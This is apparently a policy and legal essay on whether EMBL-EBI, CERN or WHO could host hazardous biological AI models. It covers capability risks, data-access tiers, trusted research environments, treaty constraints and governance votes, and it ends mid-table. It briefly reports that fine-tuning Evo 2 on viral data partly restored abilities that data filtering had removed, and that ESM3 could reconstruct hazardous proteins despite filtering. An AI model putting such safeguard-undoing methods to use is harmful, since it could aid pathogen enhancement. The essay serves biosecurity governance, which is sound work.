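# EMBL-EBI, CERN and WHO as possible hosts for hazardous biological AI models

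## Hazardous biological models and the tasks of a host

Biological AI models learn mainly from biological data, such as protein and genome sequences, and predict how biological molecules behave or propose new ones. They differ from chatbots in their training data. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to models trained on substantial amounts of data other than ordinary language, including sequences, molecular structures, measurements of function and images. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California, learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA and can write long stretches of it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used such models to predict how the virus might change and to speed up work on vaccines.

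Some of these models could also help somebody make a pathogen more dangerous. A biological AI model counts as hazardous when experts judge that this help would be substantial. Several biosecurity groups want hazardous models kept in secure computing environments that only vetted researchers can enter. The host is the institution that keeps a model there, runs it for users and is responsible for its security. Developers could host their own models, but most work in universities, which seldom have the staff or money to run a secure service for years. Many models are also developed across borders. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 survey of 1,196 models, found that 249 of the 865 models with known makers came from organizations in more than one country. This gives an international host some appeal.

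The World Health Organization (WHO), founded in 1948 and based in Geneva, is the United Nations agency for health. It coordinates the response to epidemics and issues guidance to governments, including on laboratory research that could do harm.

The alternative is an intergovernmental science organization, which states create by treaty to do or support research. One example is the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), which a group of mostly European states set up in the 1970s. It has its headquarters in Heidelberg and sites in several other countries. One of those sites, the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) near Cambridge in England, does computational work and maintains many of the public databases that biologists rely on, including the AlphaFold Database of predicted protein structures.

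Twelve European states founded CERN, the particle-physics laboratory on the French–Swiss border, in 1954. Thousands of visiting scientists use its accelerators and computing network. CERN does not specialise in biology, so it is relevant here mainly for how it is set up and run.

No published plan appears to make EMBL-EBI a host for hazardous models, so the arguments for and against it have to be based on the treaties and on what each body has done so far.

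### Capabilities of concern

Biologists were debating this kind of risk long before AI. "Dual-use research of concern" is life-science research whose results someone could turn directly against public health, and in 2024 the United States government issued a policy that sorts such research by its possible outcomes. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) matches each outcome with the AI model abilities that could bring it about, which it calls capabilities of concern. Broadly, these are abilities to predict or design changes that would make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease, escape existing immunity, resist treatment, infect new hosts or evade diagnostic tests.

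Pannu and colleagues put pandemics first because a transmissible pathogen can keep spreading after people lose control of it. A toxin, or a disease that does not pass from person to person, can kill many people, but the harm is self-limiting. Pannu and colleagues also want evaluators to judge a model by what it can do rather than by which named pathogens it covers, since lists of pathogens go out of date quickly and can give false reassurance. I think this is scientifically right, but it makes a host's job harder.

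A host can easily check a model against a list, but the model's capabilities have to be measured, and in 2025 no government had yet published standard tests for biological models.

It is uncertain how close the danger is. In their September 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) knew of no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen from start to finish with laboratory confirmation. In the closest work they reviewed, researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor to write whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting phages were viable. Most people still lack the necessary hands-on skills. In a randomized study of 153 participants, access to mid-2025 chatbots did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. Because that trial tested beginners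 using general-purpose models that are now more than a year old, it gives little reassurance about what a trained team could do with a specialized biological model.

### What leaving data out does to a model

Two developers have tried to keep dangerous abilities out of their models by removing data before training. EvolutionaryScale left viral proteins out of the training data for a version of its protein model, ESM3, and that version did noticeably worse on virus benchmarks. The Evo 2 team excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes plants and animals, including humans. Evo 2 then did poorly at predicting how mutations affect the fitness of viruses that infect humans.

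Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) cite both results in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* and add another that some of them produced. Those researchers fine-tuned Evo 2, which its developers had released openly. Fine-tuning means continuing a finished model's training on a small specialized dataset, in this case one drawn from 110 viruses that infect humans. The fine-tuned model was better than the original at predicting other human-infecting viral sequences, which the team had held back for testing, and at identifying variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. Chan and colleagues describe the recovered ability as modest.

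The evidence comes from a handful of experiments, one of them run by people who favour data controls, but the results agree. Leaving data out of training weakens a model on the matching tasks, and anyone who holds both the missing data and the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which let whoever has a copy run and alter it) can undo part of the effect. Filtering alone is also incomplete. Chan and colleagues cite adversarial testing in which ESM3 could often reconstruct known hazardous proteins from partial prompts, although its developers had removed such sequences from the training data.

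Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their assumption that the most worrying abilities depend on functional data, meaning laboratory measurements that link a sequence to what the virus does. Several existing models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If large models learn to generalize from plain sequences, restricting access to functional data will protect less than they hope.

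### Biosecurity Data Levels

Based on this evidence, Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL) that grade pathogen data by the capability it could give an AI model. The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond.

| Level | Data covered | Proposed controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All biological data outside the levels below | None; monitoring is optional |
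| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, audit logs, limits on download rates |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range and survival in the environment, for virus families able to cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity, hardware keys, watermarks in the data |
| BDL-3 | Data on transmissibility, severity, immune escape and resistance to treatment, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of each use, work inside a trusted research environment |
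| BDL-4 | Data on variants with enhanced versions of such traits, for virus families likely to cause human pandemics | Advance screening of users, a trusted research environment with the closest monitoring |

The great majority of biological data would stay at BDL-0. The scheme covers only newly created data, because older data has already been widely copied, and its designers call the level assignments preliminary. More than 100 researchers support the general idea of data controls, which they called for after the fiftieth-anniversary Asilomar conference on biotechnology in 2025. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reports that they endorsed the framework itself, which overstates their support because the five levels came later.

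Access controls could slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a writer at the University of Virginia, applies the scheme to the first days of that pandemic, when laboratories everywhere needed data at once. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. That helps only if somebody has the authority to lift them within days, which matters for the choice of host.

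BDL grades data, not models, but it can be used to identify a hazardous model early. Hanke and colleagues propose that reviewers weigh risks and benefits before training starts whenever a developer plans to use data at BDL-1 or above, or can reasonably expect the model to have a capability of concern. A host could use the same criteria to decide which models to take in.

### Managed access

Managed access means that only vetted users can work with a tool or dataset, with stricter checks where the risk is higher. Biologists already know mild forms of it, such as GISAID, the database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, which asks users to provide an institutional email address and agree to its terms.

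*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington, extends the idea to models. It sorts tools into four risk levels and distinguishes two ways of providing them. A developer can hand over the full model, with its code, data and weights, or keep the model and let users send queries and get answers through an application programming interface (API).

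How much a user has to prove depends on how the host provides the tool. At the highest risk level, a person who wants the full model must be identifiable, belong to a legitimate institution and have a specific project that requires the tool. A checker might ask for grant documents and call a colleague who knows the plans. A person who only wants API access needs a reason to use the tool but no documented project. The API requirements are looser because the host can see the queries, flag unusual patterns and keep the built-in safeguards in place, whereas someone who has the full model can remove the safeguards.

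Deciding who counts as legitimate is harder than the levels suggest. In interviews with Carter and Butchello, several experts warned that the usual signs of legitimacy favour established, well-funded institutions over newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. An international host would face this complaint the first time it refused a request. One expert wanted a person, not an automated check, to make the decision.

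### Inside a trusted research environment

Vetting users is not enough to protect the most sensitive material, because an approved user can still leak a file. In a trusted research environment, approved users run their code on a secure computing system that holds the material, and only checked outputs leave. OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States have let researchers analyse patient records this way for years.

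Operators usually organize the work under five headings, the "Five Safes", which Bloomfield and colleagues adapt to biological data.

1. Safe data: custodians grade the material by hazard and load only what the project needs. Where they can, they store derived summaries in place of raw sequences.
2. Safe people: users prove who they are with more than a password, their institutions sign an access agreement, and some environments require training in biosecurity.
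3. Safe projects: reviewers check that the purpose serves the public interest. The agreement binds the user to that purpose and forbids dangerous aims.
4. Safe settings: the user's code runs on an isolated machine that accepts no connections from the internet, and the system logs the activity. If users train a new model on high-hazard data inside, they cannot take its weights out.
5. Safe outputs: before anything leaves, a reviewer examines it for private information and for biological hazard, and holds back dangerous sequences or step-by-step protocols.

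Hanke and colleagues apply the same arrangement to models. The custodian puts the hazardous model inside the environment, and users can run it there but cannot export it.

The health examples are an imperfect fit because they do not involve training large AI models, which needs many specialized chips inside the locked zone. Bloomfield and colleagues expect this to be expensive, and they regard durably hiding data from the people computing on it as an unsolved and perhaps impossible problem. The fifth step changes most. A checker of health statistics looks for a table that might identify a patient, whereas someone using a hazardous model to design a vaccine may need to take out the kind of sequence that a biosecurity checker is meant to stop. Telling a useful design from a dangerous one takes expertise that few institutions have.

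### Five tasks of a host

Hosting a hazardous model breaks down into five tasks, and one institution need not do them all.

- Keeping the weights: storing the authorized copies and preventing anyone, staff included, from taking them.
- Running the computers: providing the machines, the isolated workspaces and the logs.
- Deciding who gets access: judging each applicant and project, and withdrawing permission when necessary.
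- Setting the rules: determining which models count as hazardous, what applicants must show and what may leave.
- Answering for failures: investigating a leak or misuse, informing those at risk and bearing the legal and financial consequences.

A hypothetical request shows how the tasks of a host differ. A virologist at a public-health institute in Dakar wants to know whether a stockpiled antibody treatment will still work against the strains now reaching her hospitals. A hazardous model can rank those strains by how likely each is to escape the treatment. The rule-setting body has already placed the model at the top risk level and written down what applicants must prove. An access committee checks her identity and publications, reads her grant, calls her director, and approves six months' work on that one question. The computing operator opens an isolated workspace, and she uploads her strain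 data and code to it. The custodian of the weights loads the model into the workspace, where she can run it but cannot copy it. Finally, an output checker employed by the operator applies the rule-setters' criteria, releases the ranking, and withholds a file of new sequences that the model also generated.

An employee of the operator might copy the model's weights to a private disk. The custodian would then have lost control of the model, although the theft happened on the operator's machines and the access committee had approved none of the people involved. Unless the institutions had agreed beforehand who is responsible for such a theft, each could blame another. Bloomfield and colleagues consider at length how scientists could appeal failed access requests, but not who would compensate the public after a leak.

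The tasks can also conflict when one institution holds several of them. Bloomfield and colleagues want a neutral arbiter to enforce the rules, neither hostile to scientists nor made up of their patrons. They base this on the example of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which both funds most American biomedical research grants and oversees how grantees behave. For human genetic data, the NIH uses data access committees to decide who may use a restricted dataset. These committees can take months to decide on a request, and researchers they refuse have almost no way to appeal. For pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the United States Congress create an independent board to write the rules. Researchers would do the first classification, local committees would handle review, and a separate public or private body would be paid to build the computing platform.

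### Weights already released

No host can recall weights that a developer has published. Hanke and colleagues call such models "irrevocably distributed", and every safeguard that Chan and colleagues list, from monitoring to withdrawing a user's access, depends on somebody still controlling the only copies. Publication also leads to derivative models. Of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's database, 253 are fine-tuned versions of earlier ones, and 58 of those descend from a single family of protein models, ESM-2.

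About 23% of the models in the database have open weights, and a host could not fully protect all the rest. Developers share the training data for 46% of the models and the training code for 28%, and biological models cost little to train compared with the largest chatbots, so outsiders can rebuild some models without the weights. Developers also do not seem to guard dangerous tools more closely than others. An analysis that Chan and colleagues cite found no correlation between a tool's capacity for misuse and how openly available it was. Among the 57 leading tools assessed in detail, 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

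Epoch AI found that only 3.2% of the 1,196 models have a documented safeguard of any kind, whether a filter on outputs, a restriction on users or the removal of dangerous training data. More than half of the models with safeguards are frontier chatbots, which the database includes because they can also help with biology. Among all other models, 1.4% have a documented safeguard. Epoch AI did not test whether the safeguards work, and it warns that users can remove some of them when the weights are public. Only 3.8% of the models are available solely through an API, the arrangement closest to what a host would offer.

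## What the founding treaties of EMBL, CERN and WHO allow

Unlike a university, which can set up a restricted service on its own authority, an organization created by treaty has only the powers its member states gave it and needs their consent to gain more. The treaties of EMBL, CERN and WHO predate biological AI models by decades. Whether any of the three could lawfully hold a hazardous model and restrict access to it therefore depends on how member states interpret those treaties, or on whether they can agree to amend them.

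### Three statements of purpose

Ten states signed the EMBL Agreement in Geneva on 10 May 1973. Article II, as reprinted in EMBL's *Agreement establishing the European Molecular Biology Laboratory* (2012), requires the laboratory to promote co-operation among European states in fundamental research, advanced instrumentation and advanced teaching in molecular biology and closely related fields. EMBL must concentrate on "work not normally or easily carried out in national institutions" and must publish its results or otherwise make them "generally available". This publication clause is the main legal obstacle to keeping a hazardous model at EMBL.

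The same article sets out a programme with four parts: research on basic biological processes, the development and use of instruments and technology, working space and research facilities for visiting scientists, and advanced training.

CERN's founders had written much the same publication clause twenty years earlier. Europhysics News' *European Molecular Biology Laboratory* (1973), a short notice of the signing, reported that the EMBL treaty followed the CERN model. But CERN's treaty limits it to its field more tightly than EMBL's does. Under Article II of the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), CERN must "confine" its activities to building and running laboratories for research on high-energy particles and organizing international co-operation in nuclear research. EMBL need only "concentrate" on its kind of work, which leaves some room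 for work at the margins of its field. No reasonable reading of CERN's permitted activities includes a biological AI model. CERN is relevant here mostly because governments have already adapted its treaty once for biology.

The *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) gives WHO a single objective in Article 1, the highest possible level of health for all peoples. Article 2 lists 22 functions that serve this objective, including directing and co-ordinating international health work, conducting research, and setting international standards for biological and pharmaceutical products. The last function is a general power to take all necessary action towards the objective. The Constitution has no clause requiring publication, so WHO could hold a model and keep it closed without breaching it.

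### Work for military requirements

CERN's founders also wrote that the organization "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". The sentence is the same in HMSO's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1960), the British government's printing of the original treaty, and in the amended version of 1971, although member states rewrote much of Article II in between.

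The EMBL Agreement has no such sentence. If its drafters were working from the CERN text, they presumably left the sentence out on purpose, but the Agreement contains no explanation. Everything EMBL does must still serve the purposes in Article II, so the omission does not amount to permission.

The difference matters for biodefence, which uses vaccines, treatments and detection to protect people against the deliberate release of a pathogen. Defence ministries fund much of this work, which is lawful. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but lets states keep small amounts of dangerous agents for protective purposes.

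If an army laboratory asked whether a vaccine meant for soldiers would still work against an altered strain, a host bound by CERN's wording would probably have to refuse, because the army's need is a military requirement even when the purpose is defensive. The host could accept the same question from a civilian health agency. The answer is unclear for a university group with army funding whose results would also protect civilians, because the Convention does not define "military requirements".

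No military bar would prevent EMBL from accepting any of the three requests. Its Council, in which each member state has one vote, could exclude military projects by an ordinary majority through the conditions it sets for visiting scientists. A later majority could reverse that decision.

It is unclear which arrangement suits a hazardous model better. A model that ranks the variants most likely to escape a vaccine is as useful to an attacker as to a defender, and governments outside the host's membership would worry most about military users. A treaty ban on military work would reassure them, but it would also turn away defensive work that saves lives. Without a ban, an access committee would have to judge each military applicant's intentions with little evidence beyond the applicant's own account. The WHO Constitution has no military clause either, so the only limit in its text is that the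 work must serve health.

### The argument from the publication clause

A member state that opposed hosting at EMBL could put its legal case like this:

1. EMBL must publish the results of its experimental and theoretical work, or otherwise make them generally available.
2. A model that EMBL holds is such a result.
3. A model that only vetted users can run is neither published nor generally available.
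4. So EMBL cannot lawfully keep a hazardous model closed.

The duty to publish is hard to dispute because the wording is mandatory and has no exception for security. Under Article III of the CERN Convention, a member state need not share information if it considers that sharing would harm its own security. This exemption covers information the states hold and does not allow CERN to withhold its own results. The EMBL Agreement has no such exemption. However, the publication clause sets no deadline, so EMBL could defend a delay more easily than permanent secrecy.

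EMBL's practice suggests that it reads the clause with some flexibility. Its internal policy, *Open Science and Open Access* (2021), cites the clause as its basis and in some ways goes further than the clause. EMBL expects staff to release all research outputs without delay, including data, software, hardware designs and protocols. Staff who break the policy risk disciplinary action, and compliance counts in their performance reviews. Yet the Director-General can grant exceptions case by case, including on security grounds. Each exception must be explicit, precisely scoped and granted before the act it covers, and most are meant to be temporary.

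An internal policy cannot override a treaty, so the security exception is lawful only if the treaty's publication clause leaves room for it. EMBL must have assumed that it does. This helps the case for hosting, but the exceptions expire. They suit a dataset that will be safe to release in two years, whereas a hazardous model might have to stay closed indefinitely, with the Director-General renewing its exception each time. The policy also makes the Director-General alone responsible for a decision that governments may want to make themselves. EMBL updated the policy in July 2025 and kept a section on exceptions.

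EMBL's working habits also favour openness. The case study *Implementing an Open Science Policy at EMBL* found high and rising use of open data and open-source software over the policy's first three years. By contrast, Germany's national public health institute, the Robert Koch Institute (RKI), routinely reviews its projects for possible misuse and limits the danger partly by controlling what it publishes. The RKI's code of conduct, in *Dual use potential of life sciences research*, sets out this practice. EMBL staff would need an exception to do the same.

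Some restricted models might still count as "generally available" under EMBL's treaty. The French text, which is as authoritative as the English and German, requires results to be *généralement accessibles* (generally accessible). A model is arguably accessible if any scientist with a proper reason can send it queries, much as an article behind a paywall still counts as published. That argument is plausible for a model that EMBL offers widely through an API with light checks. It fails for the most hazardous models, because a committee would admit only a few named people for one project each, which would leave "generally" with almost no meaning.

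### When a model counts as a result

The objection rests mainly on the premise that a model EMBL holds is a result of EMBL's work. Whether that is true depends on where the model came from.

The objection is strongest for a model that EMBL scientists trained themselves, because training is experimental work and the weights are its result. EMBL could reply that the weights are an instrument, which Article II treats separately from results, and that nobody expects CERN to give away its accelerators to satisfy its own publication clause. EMBL would then publish the paper, the method and the benchmark scores but withhold the weights. However, anyone can copy a file of weights in minutes, so weights are much easier to share than an accelerator, and EMBL's policy already covers software and even hardware designs. Withholding the weights might also fail, because outsiders could use a full account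 of the data and method to rebuild the model. EMBL would be in a stronger position if it did not train hazardous models at all.

EMBL could much more easily host a model deposited by an outside developer. The clause covers the results of the work "of the Laboratory", and storing someone else's model does not make it EMBL's work. EMBL has legal capacity to sign contracts, so it could accept a model on written conditions about who may use it. EMBL-EBI already holds restricted human genetic data for outside institutions in the European Genome-phenome Archive, which suggests that members accept closed deposits in practice.

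The difficulty starts when EMBL staff work on the model. If they fine-tune it, the new weights are arguably theirs. If they test it for dangerous abilities, the findings are certainly results of the laboratory, including any detailed account of how the model produced a dangerous sequence, which a host should withhold. EMBL's policy also covers service development, so the code for the secure platform would be open by default. Publishing most of that code would do no harm and might help outsiders find weaknesses, but publishing the rules that flag suspicious queries would help people avoid them. A deposit contract would therefore need to leave testing to someone else, or the Council would need to agree in advance on which test results EMBL could publish.

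It is less clear whether the treaty requires EMBL to publish a visiting scientist's results. If the Dakar virologist's ranking of strains and the file that the output checker withheld are her own work, EMBL does not have to publish either. But research facilities for visiting scientists are part of EMBL's programme under Article II, and visitors work under the Director-General's authority, so an objector could argue that her results are the laboratory's. EMBL's policy lends this argument some support, because EMBL regards itself as custodian of the data its facilities produce and expects outside users to make their raw data public.

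The better reading is that EMBL provides the facility and the visitor does the research, at least when no EMBL scientist takes part. The policy also states only an expectation about raw data, under the principle "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". EMBL applies that principle to data controlled for regulatory or ethical reasons, which might not include a committee's judgement about biosecurity. The Council can deal with this by setting general conditions for visitors. Those conditions apply to people "invited to work at the Laboratory", a 1973 phrase that may not cover someone who logs in from Senegal, so EMBL would want the same terms in its contract with that person's institute.

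This would matter in practice only if a member state raised a dispute. Under Article XII of the Agreement, a dispute between member states over its meaning goes first to the Council, and if the Council cannot settle it, any party can take it to the International Court of Justice. A scientist whose request EMBL refused would have no claim under that article. The Council could reduce the risk of a dispute by adopting a shared interpretation before the first deposit arrived. A majority could pass it, but an outvoted state could still go to the court, so a unanimous decision would be far safer.

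### Fundamental research and national institutions

Even if the publication clause allowed a closed model, running a service for vetted users would still have to fit EMBL's purposes. A service is not itself fundamental research, but EMBL has provided facilities for other people's work from the beginning. Europhysics News reported plans for out-stations at DESY, the accelerator centre in Hamburg, and at the Laue-Langevin Laboratory in Grenoble. A computing system that lets visitors use a rare and expensive model is a similar kind of facility.

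The case for EMBL is weakest on visitors' purposes, because its programme concerns basic biological processes. A study of how a viral protein changes shape fits easily, but checking whether a stockpiled antibody still works is applied public health, and a company's drug design is further still from basic biology. Much of the demand for a hazardous model would come from people making treatments and vaccines. The Agreement does not forbid EMBL to help them, because it only sets out where EMBL should concentrate its efforts. However, a service that did mostly applied work would be difficult to defend on those terms.

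Whether national institutions could "normally or easily" run such a service depends on the country. Few universities have the staff or money, but the secure environments for patient records in England and the United States suggest that some countries could probably manage it. Under Article II, EMBL is to avoid duplicating work that research institutions are doing. If several large countries built their own systems for biological models, the case for EMBL hosting one would rest on the states that could not afford their own. That would still be a respectable case, since EMBL exists for co-operation between states.

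EMBL's Article II is the worst fit for tasks that involve judgement about security. Storing model weights and running computers resemble the work of a scientific facility. Deciding that a model is too dangerous to publish, or that a foreign laboratory cannot have access, is closer to regulation, and Article II does not mention such decisions. EMBL's legal position would be safer if it applied rules that somebody else had written.

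### Changing the mandate

Member states that wanted to remove these doubts could change the mandate, and the procedures differ a great deal between the three organizations.

| Step | EMBL | CERN | WHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take on a new activity | Unanimous vote of members present and voting, if it changes the programme | Two thirds of all members, within the listed activities only | Majority of members present and voting |
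| Sign a formal agreement with another international body | Unanimous vote of members present and voting | Two thirds of all members | Two thirds of members present and voting |
| Amend the treaty | Every member must accept | Every member must accept | Two-thirds vote, then acceptance by two thirds of members |
| Original treaty, from signature to entry into force | 10 May 1973 to 4 July 1974 | 1 July 1953 to 29 September 1954 | 22 July 1946 to 7 April 1948 |

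A programme change is the quickest formal route at EMBL. The Council could add a secure service for hazardous models to the four existing parts of the programme. This would need a unanimous vote of the members present and voting, so a single vote against would block it. A government with doubts could abstain and let the change pass without endorsing it, because international bodies usually do not count abstentions as votes.

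The Council's power covers the programme in the second paragraph of Article II, but the publication clause and the purpose of fundamental research are in the first. A unanimous vote could therefore make the service an official part of EMBL's work without exempting it from the duty to publish. The vote might even make that duty harder to avoid, because EMBL could less easily describe research in its official programme as somebody else's.

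Only an amendment can change the clause itself. Any member state can propose one, and the Council must discuss it at its next ordinary session. Every member then has to notify the Swiss government in writing that it accepts, and the amendment takes effect thirty days after the last notice arrives. Abstaining does not count as acceptance, and because there is no deadline for sending a notice, a member could block the change by never replying. The wording could be short, for instance a sentence allowing the Council to restrict results that would create a serious danger to public health, but governments that value EMBL's openness might fear that later Councils would apply it more broadly than intended.

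CERN's history gives some idea of how long an amendment takes. Its Convention originally provided for a single laboratory with two named accelerators. In December 1967 the Council recommended changing it to allow more than one laboratory and a much larger machine, both well within CERN's existing field. The changes came into force a little over three years later, in January 1971. An amendment to let CERN hold biological models would go through the same procedure, but its connection to CERN's work would be far less obvious. A two-thirds vote to co-operate with another organization would not let CERN go beyond the closed list in Article II.

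States could also write a new treaty, as the founders of both laboratories did. Those treaties entered into force soon after signature, nearly fourteen months later for EMBL and nearly fifteen for CERN. The EMBL Agreement needed ratification by a majority of the ten states, including Germany, and those states had to be paying at least 70% of the contributions. The ratification dates in the United Nations' *Agreement establishing the European Molecular Biology Laboratory* (1974) show that seven of the ten had ratified by April 1974. Together they accounted for only about 61% of the contributions, so the treaty did not enter into force until the day France deposited its ratification.

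These periods exclude the time governments spent preparing the texts. The states behind CERN signed a planning agreement in February 1952, more than two and a half years before the Convention came into force. EMBL grew out of the European Molecular Biology Conference, an intergovernmental body that dated from a 1969 agreement and approved the laboratory project in June 1972. Both negotiations involved a small group of mostly European states that wanted to do science together. A treaty on dangerous models would probably take longer to negotiate, because states would have to agree on which models count as hazardous, who may use them and who pays after a leak.

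A new treaty has the large advantage that unwilling states can stay out of it. The willing states could write a narrower publication clause from the start. They could still use EMBL's staff and computers through a co-operation agreement, which EMBL's Council would have to approve unanimously.

### What WHO could do now, and what would need new rules

WHO could set up a secure computing service and a panel to judge access requests without changing its Constitution. The World Health Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, can set up its own research institutions and any other institutions it considers desirable, so it could create the computing service by an ordinary majority. It could also work with an existing national laboratory if that country's government agreed. WHO's 34-member Executive Board can appoint expert committees and take part in joint committees with other organizations,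 so the panel would need no new treaty.

The Assembly can also make recommendations on any health matter, such as which capabilities make a model hazardous or what an applicant must prove. States do not have to follow them, but each member must report every year on what it has done about them. This reporting duty gives the recommendations a little more weight than ordinary advice, and WHO could issue them long before any treaty was ready.

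WHO's Executive Board can take emergency measures and authorize the Director-General to act against an epidemic, within WHO's functions and budget. If WHO ran the service itself, these powers would be enough to lift access controls quickly during an outbreak. They would not let WHO give orders to EMBL or a national host, so a separate host would have to agree beforehand to relax its controls when WHO declared an emergency.

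Without new rules, however, WHO could not make anyone hand over a model. Its Constitution creates duties for member states, not for companies or universities. A developer could ignore a WHO recommendation and publish the model's weights. To prevent that, states would have to change their own laws, and WHO has two ways of committing them to do so.

The faster way is to adopt regulations, which bind every member that does not reject them or enter a reservation within a set period. This reverses the usual burden, because a government that does nothing ends up with the obligation. The Constitution does not list regulations among the decisions that need a two-thirds majority, although the Assembly can add to that list. The difficulty is that Article 21 allows regulations on only five subjects:

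- sanitary and quarantine requirements, and other procedures to prevent the international spread of disease;
- names and classifications for diseases, causes of death and public health practices;
- standards for diagnostic procedures;
- standards for the safety, purity and potency of biological, pharmaceutical and similar products in international trade;
- the advertising and labelling of those products.

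The first subject offers the best chance, since controlling a model that helps people make a transmissible virus is arguably a procedure to prevent the spread of disease. But the rule would apply to software long before any disease existed, and the same reasoning would cover almost any control on biological research. The fourth subject is even less promising, because a model is not a biological product in the sense that a vaccine is. A government that disliked such regulations could make a strong case that the Assembly had exceeded its powers, and it could opt out in any case.

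A convention avoids this problem, since the Assembly can adopt one on any matter within WHO's competence. Adoption needs a two-thirds vote, and the convention binds only the states that accept it. Every member must act on the question of acceptance within eighteen months and explain why if it has not accepted by then. A convention could oblige governments to make developers deposit hazardous models with an approved host, and it could assign duties to WHO itself, such as setting the access rules. But a country with many developers and no wish to restrict them could stay out, so the convention might bind only the states that needed it least.

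The remaining option is to amend the Constitution, for instance by adding hazardous models to the subjects on which WHO can make regulations. Two thirds of the Assembly would have to adopt the amendment and two thirds of the members would then have to accept it, after which it would bind all members, including those that had voted against it. Unlike at EMBL or CERN, no single state could block it. The process is slow, however. The four sets of amendments adopted in 1973, 1976, 1986 and 1998 took between four and eight years to come into force, and a 1965 amendment on members' voting rights was still not in force when WHO printed the version of the Constitution that includes those four sets.

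## Who controls and who belongs to each organization

Nearly every legal route open to EMBL, CERN or WHO ends in a vote by member states. Scientists manage the work at EMBL and CERN, but governments control both organizations through councils that resemble WHO's governing bodies. As hosts, the two laboratories are therefore more like a United Nations agency politically than their scientific management suggests.

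### What scientists decide and what states decide

EMBL's highest governing body is its Council, where each of the 29 member states has one vote and up to two delegates. The Council sets policy on scientific, technical and administrative matters and gives the Director-General guidelines. An ordinary decision needs a majority of the states present and voting. Delegates from 15 states make a quorum, so as few as eight governments could in principle decide who may use a restricted service.

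Appointing or dismissing the Director-General takes votes from at least two thirds of all members, currently 20 states. The Council sets a spending ceiling for each multi-year programme by unanimous vote, and can change it midway only by another unanimous vote. According to EMBL's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the next programme starts in 2027. If a costly hosting service were proposed after that, every voting state might have to agree to raise the ceiling.

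Two thirds of the voting states must approve EMBL's annual budget. The states in favour must also provide at least two thirds of all contributions, unless all but one of the voting states approve. Germany could therefore block the budget with either France or the United Kingdom, but no state could block it alone. In most other votes, Montenegro, which contributed €48,000 in 2025, has the same weight as Germany, which contributed €33.2 million.

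A Scientific Advisory Committee advises the Council but has no veto. Its members serve "in their own right, not as representatives of Member States". The Director-General proposes candidates after consulting the European Molecular Biology Organization, a separate scientific body, among others. The Council appoints the members and must consider the proposed names, but is not bound by them.

The Director-General and staff have more influence over daily work. The Director-General appoints most of the staff, and Article VII of the EMBL Agreement forbids all of them to seek or receive instructions from any government. If EMBL hosted a hazardous model and one member state wanted it to turn away a laboratory in a rival country, the staff could not lawfully take that government's orders. But the government could raise the matter in the Council, where a majority could adopt a guideline with the same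 effect, so the ban gives scientists little protection from a majority of member states. The ban is also hard to enforce, because the Agreement's main penalty for a state that breaks its obligations is expulsion, which is too drastic a response to a private phone call pressuring staff.

CERN has nearly the same arrangement. CERN's *Our Governance* explains that each state has two delegates, one representing the government's administration and the other national scientific interests, who share a single vote. The Council tries to get as close to unanimity as possible, even when a majority would be enough. The Scientific Policy Committee is somewhat more independent than EMBL's committee because its members elect their colleagues before the Council appoints them, but its role is still to make recommendations. The Council disregards nationality in these appointments, and some members come from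 outside the member states.

According to WHO's *World Health Assembly*, the Assembly sets policy, appoints the Director-General and approves the budget. It also elects the 34 states on the Executive Board, normally for three-year terms, with at least three from each of WHO's six regions. Under the WHO Constitution, each of those states should name a person "technically qualified in the field of health", and delegates to the Assembly should have similar expertise. WHO's staff work under the same ban on taking instructions.

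WHO's governing bodies are meant to consist of experts, but Executive Board members speak for governments. When the Board took up the United States' withdrawal in February 2026, Israel was the only member to comment, through its ambassador in Geneva, according to TAG24's *World Health Organization to decide on US withdrawal in May*.

| Decision | EMBL | CERN | WHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business | Majority of members voting | Majority of members voting | Majority of members voting |
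| Budget | Two thirds of members voting, plus a test based on contributions | Two thirds of members voting | Assembly approves it every two years |
| Choice of Director-General | Two thirds of all members | Two thirds of all members | Assembly appoints, on the Board's nomination |
| Admission of a state | Open to members of the European Molecular Biology Conference | Unanimous vote of all members | Open to any United Nations member |

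All three organizations could set up an access committee of scientists. EMBL's Council can create a new committee by a two-thirds vote of all members, and could choose people who serve in their own right, including some from outside Europe. WHO's Board has a similar power. But the governments that wrote a committee's terms of reference could rewrite them after a decision they disliked. The scientists' independence would depend more on those terms, and on how hard they were to change, than on which organization set up the committee.

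### Members and money

The three organizations differ far more in who belongs to them.

| | EMBL | CERN | WHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member states | 29 | 25 | 194, or 192 without the United States and Argentina |
| Partner states without a vote | Australia as an associate; Bulgaria and Serbia as prospective members | 11 associates, including Brazil, India, Pakistan and Ukraine | Hardly needed, since almost every state is a member |
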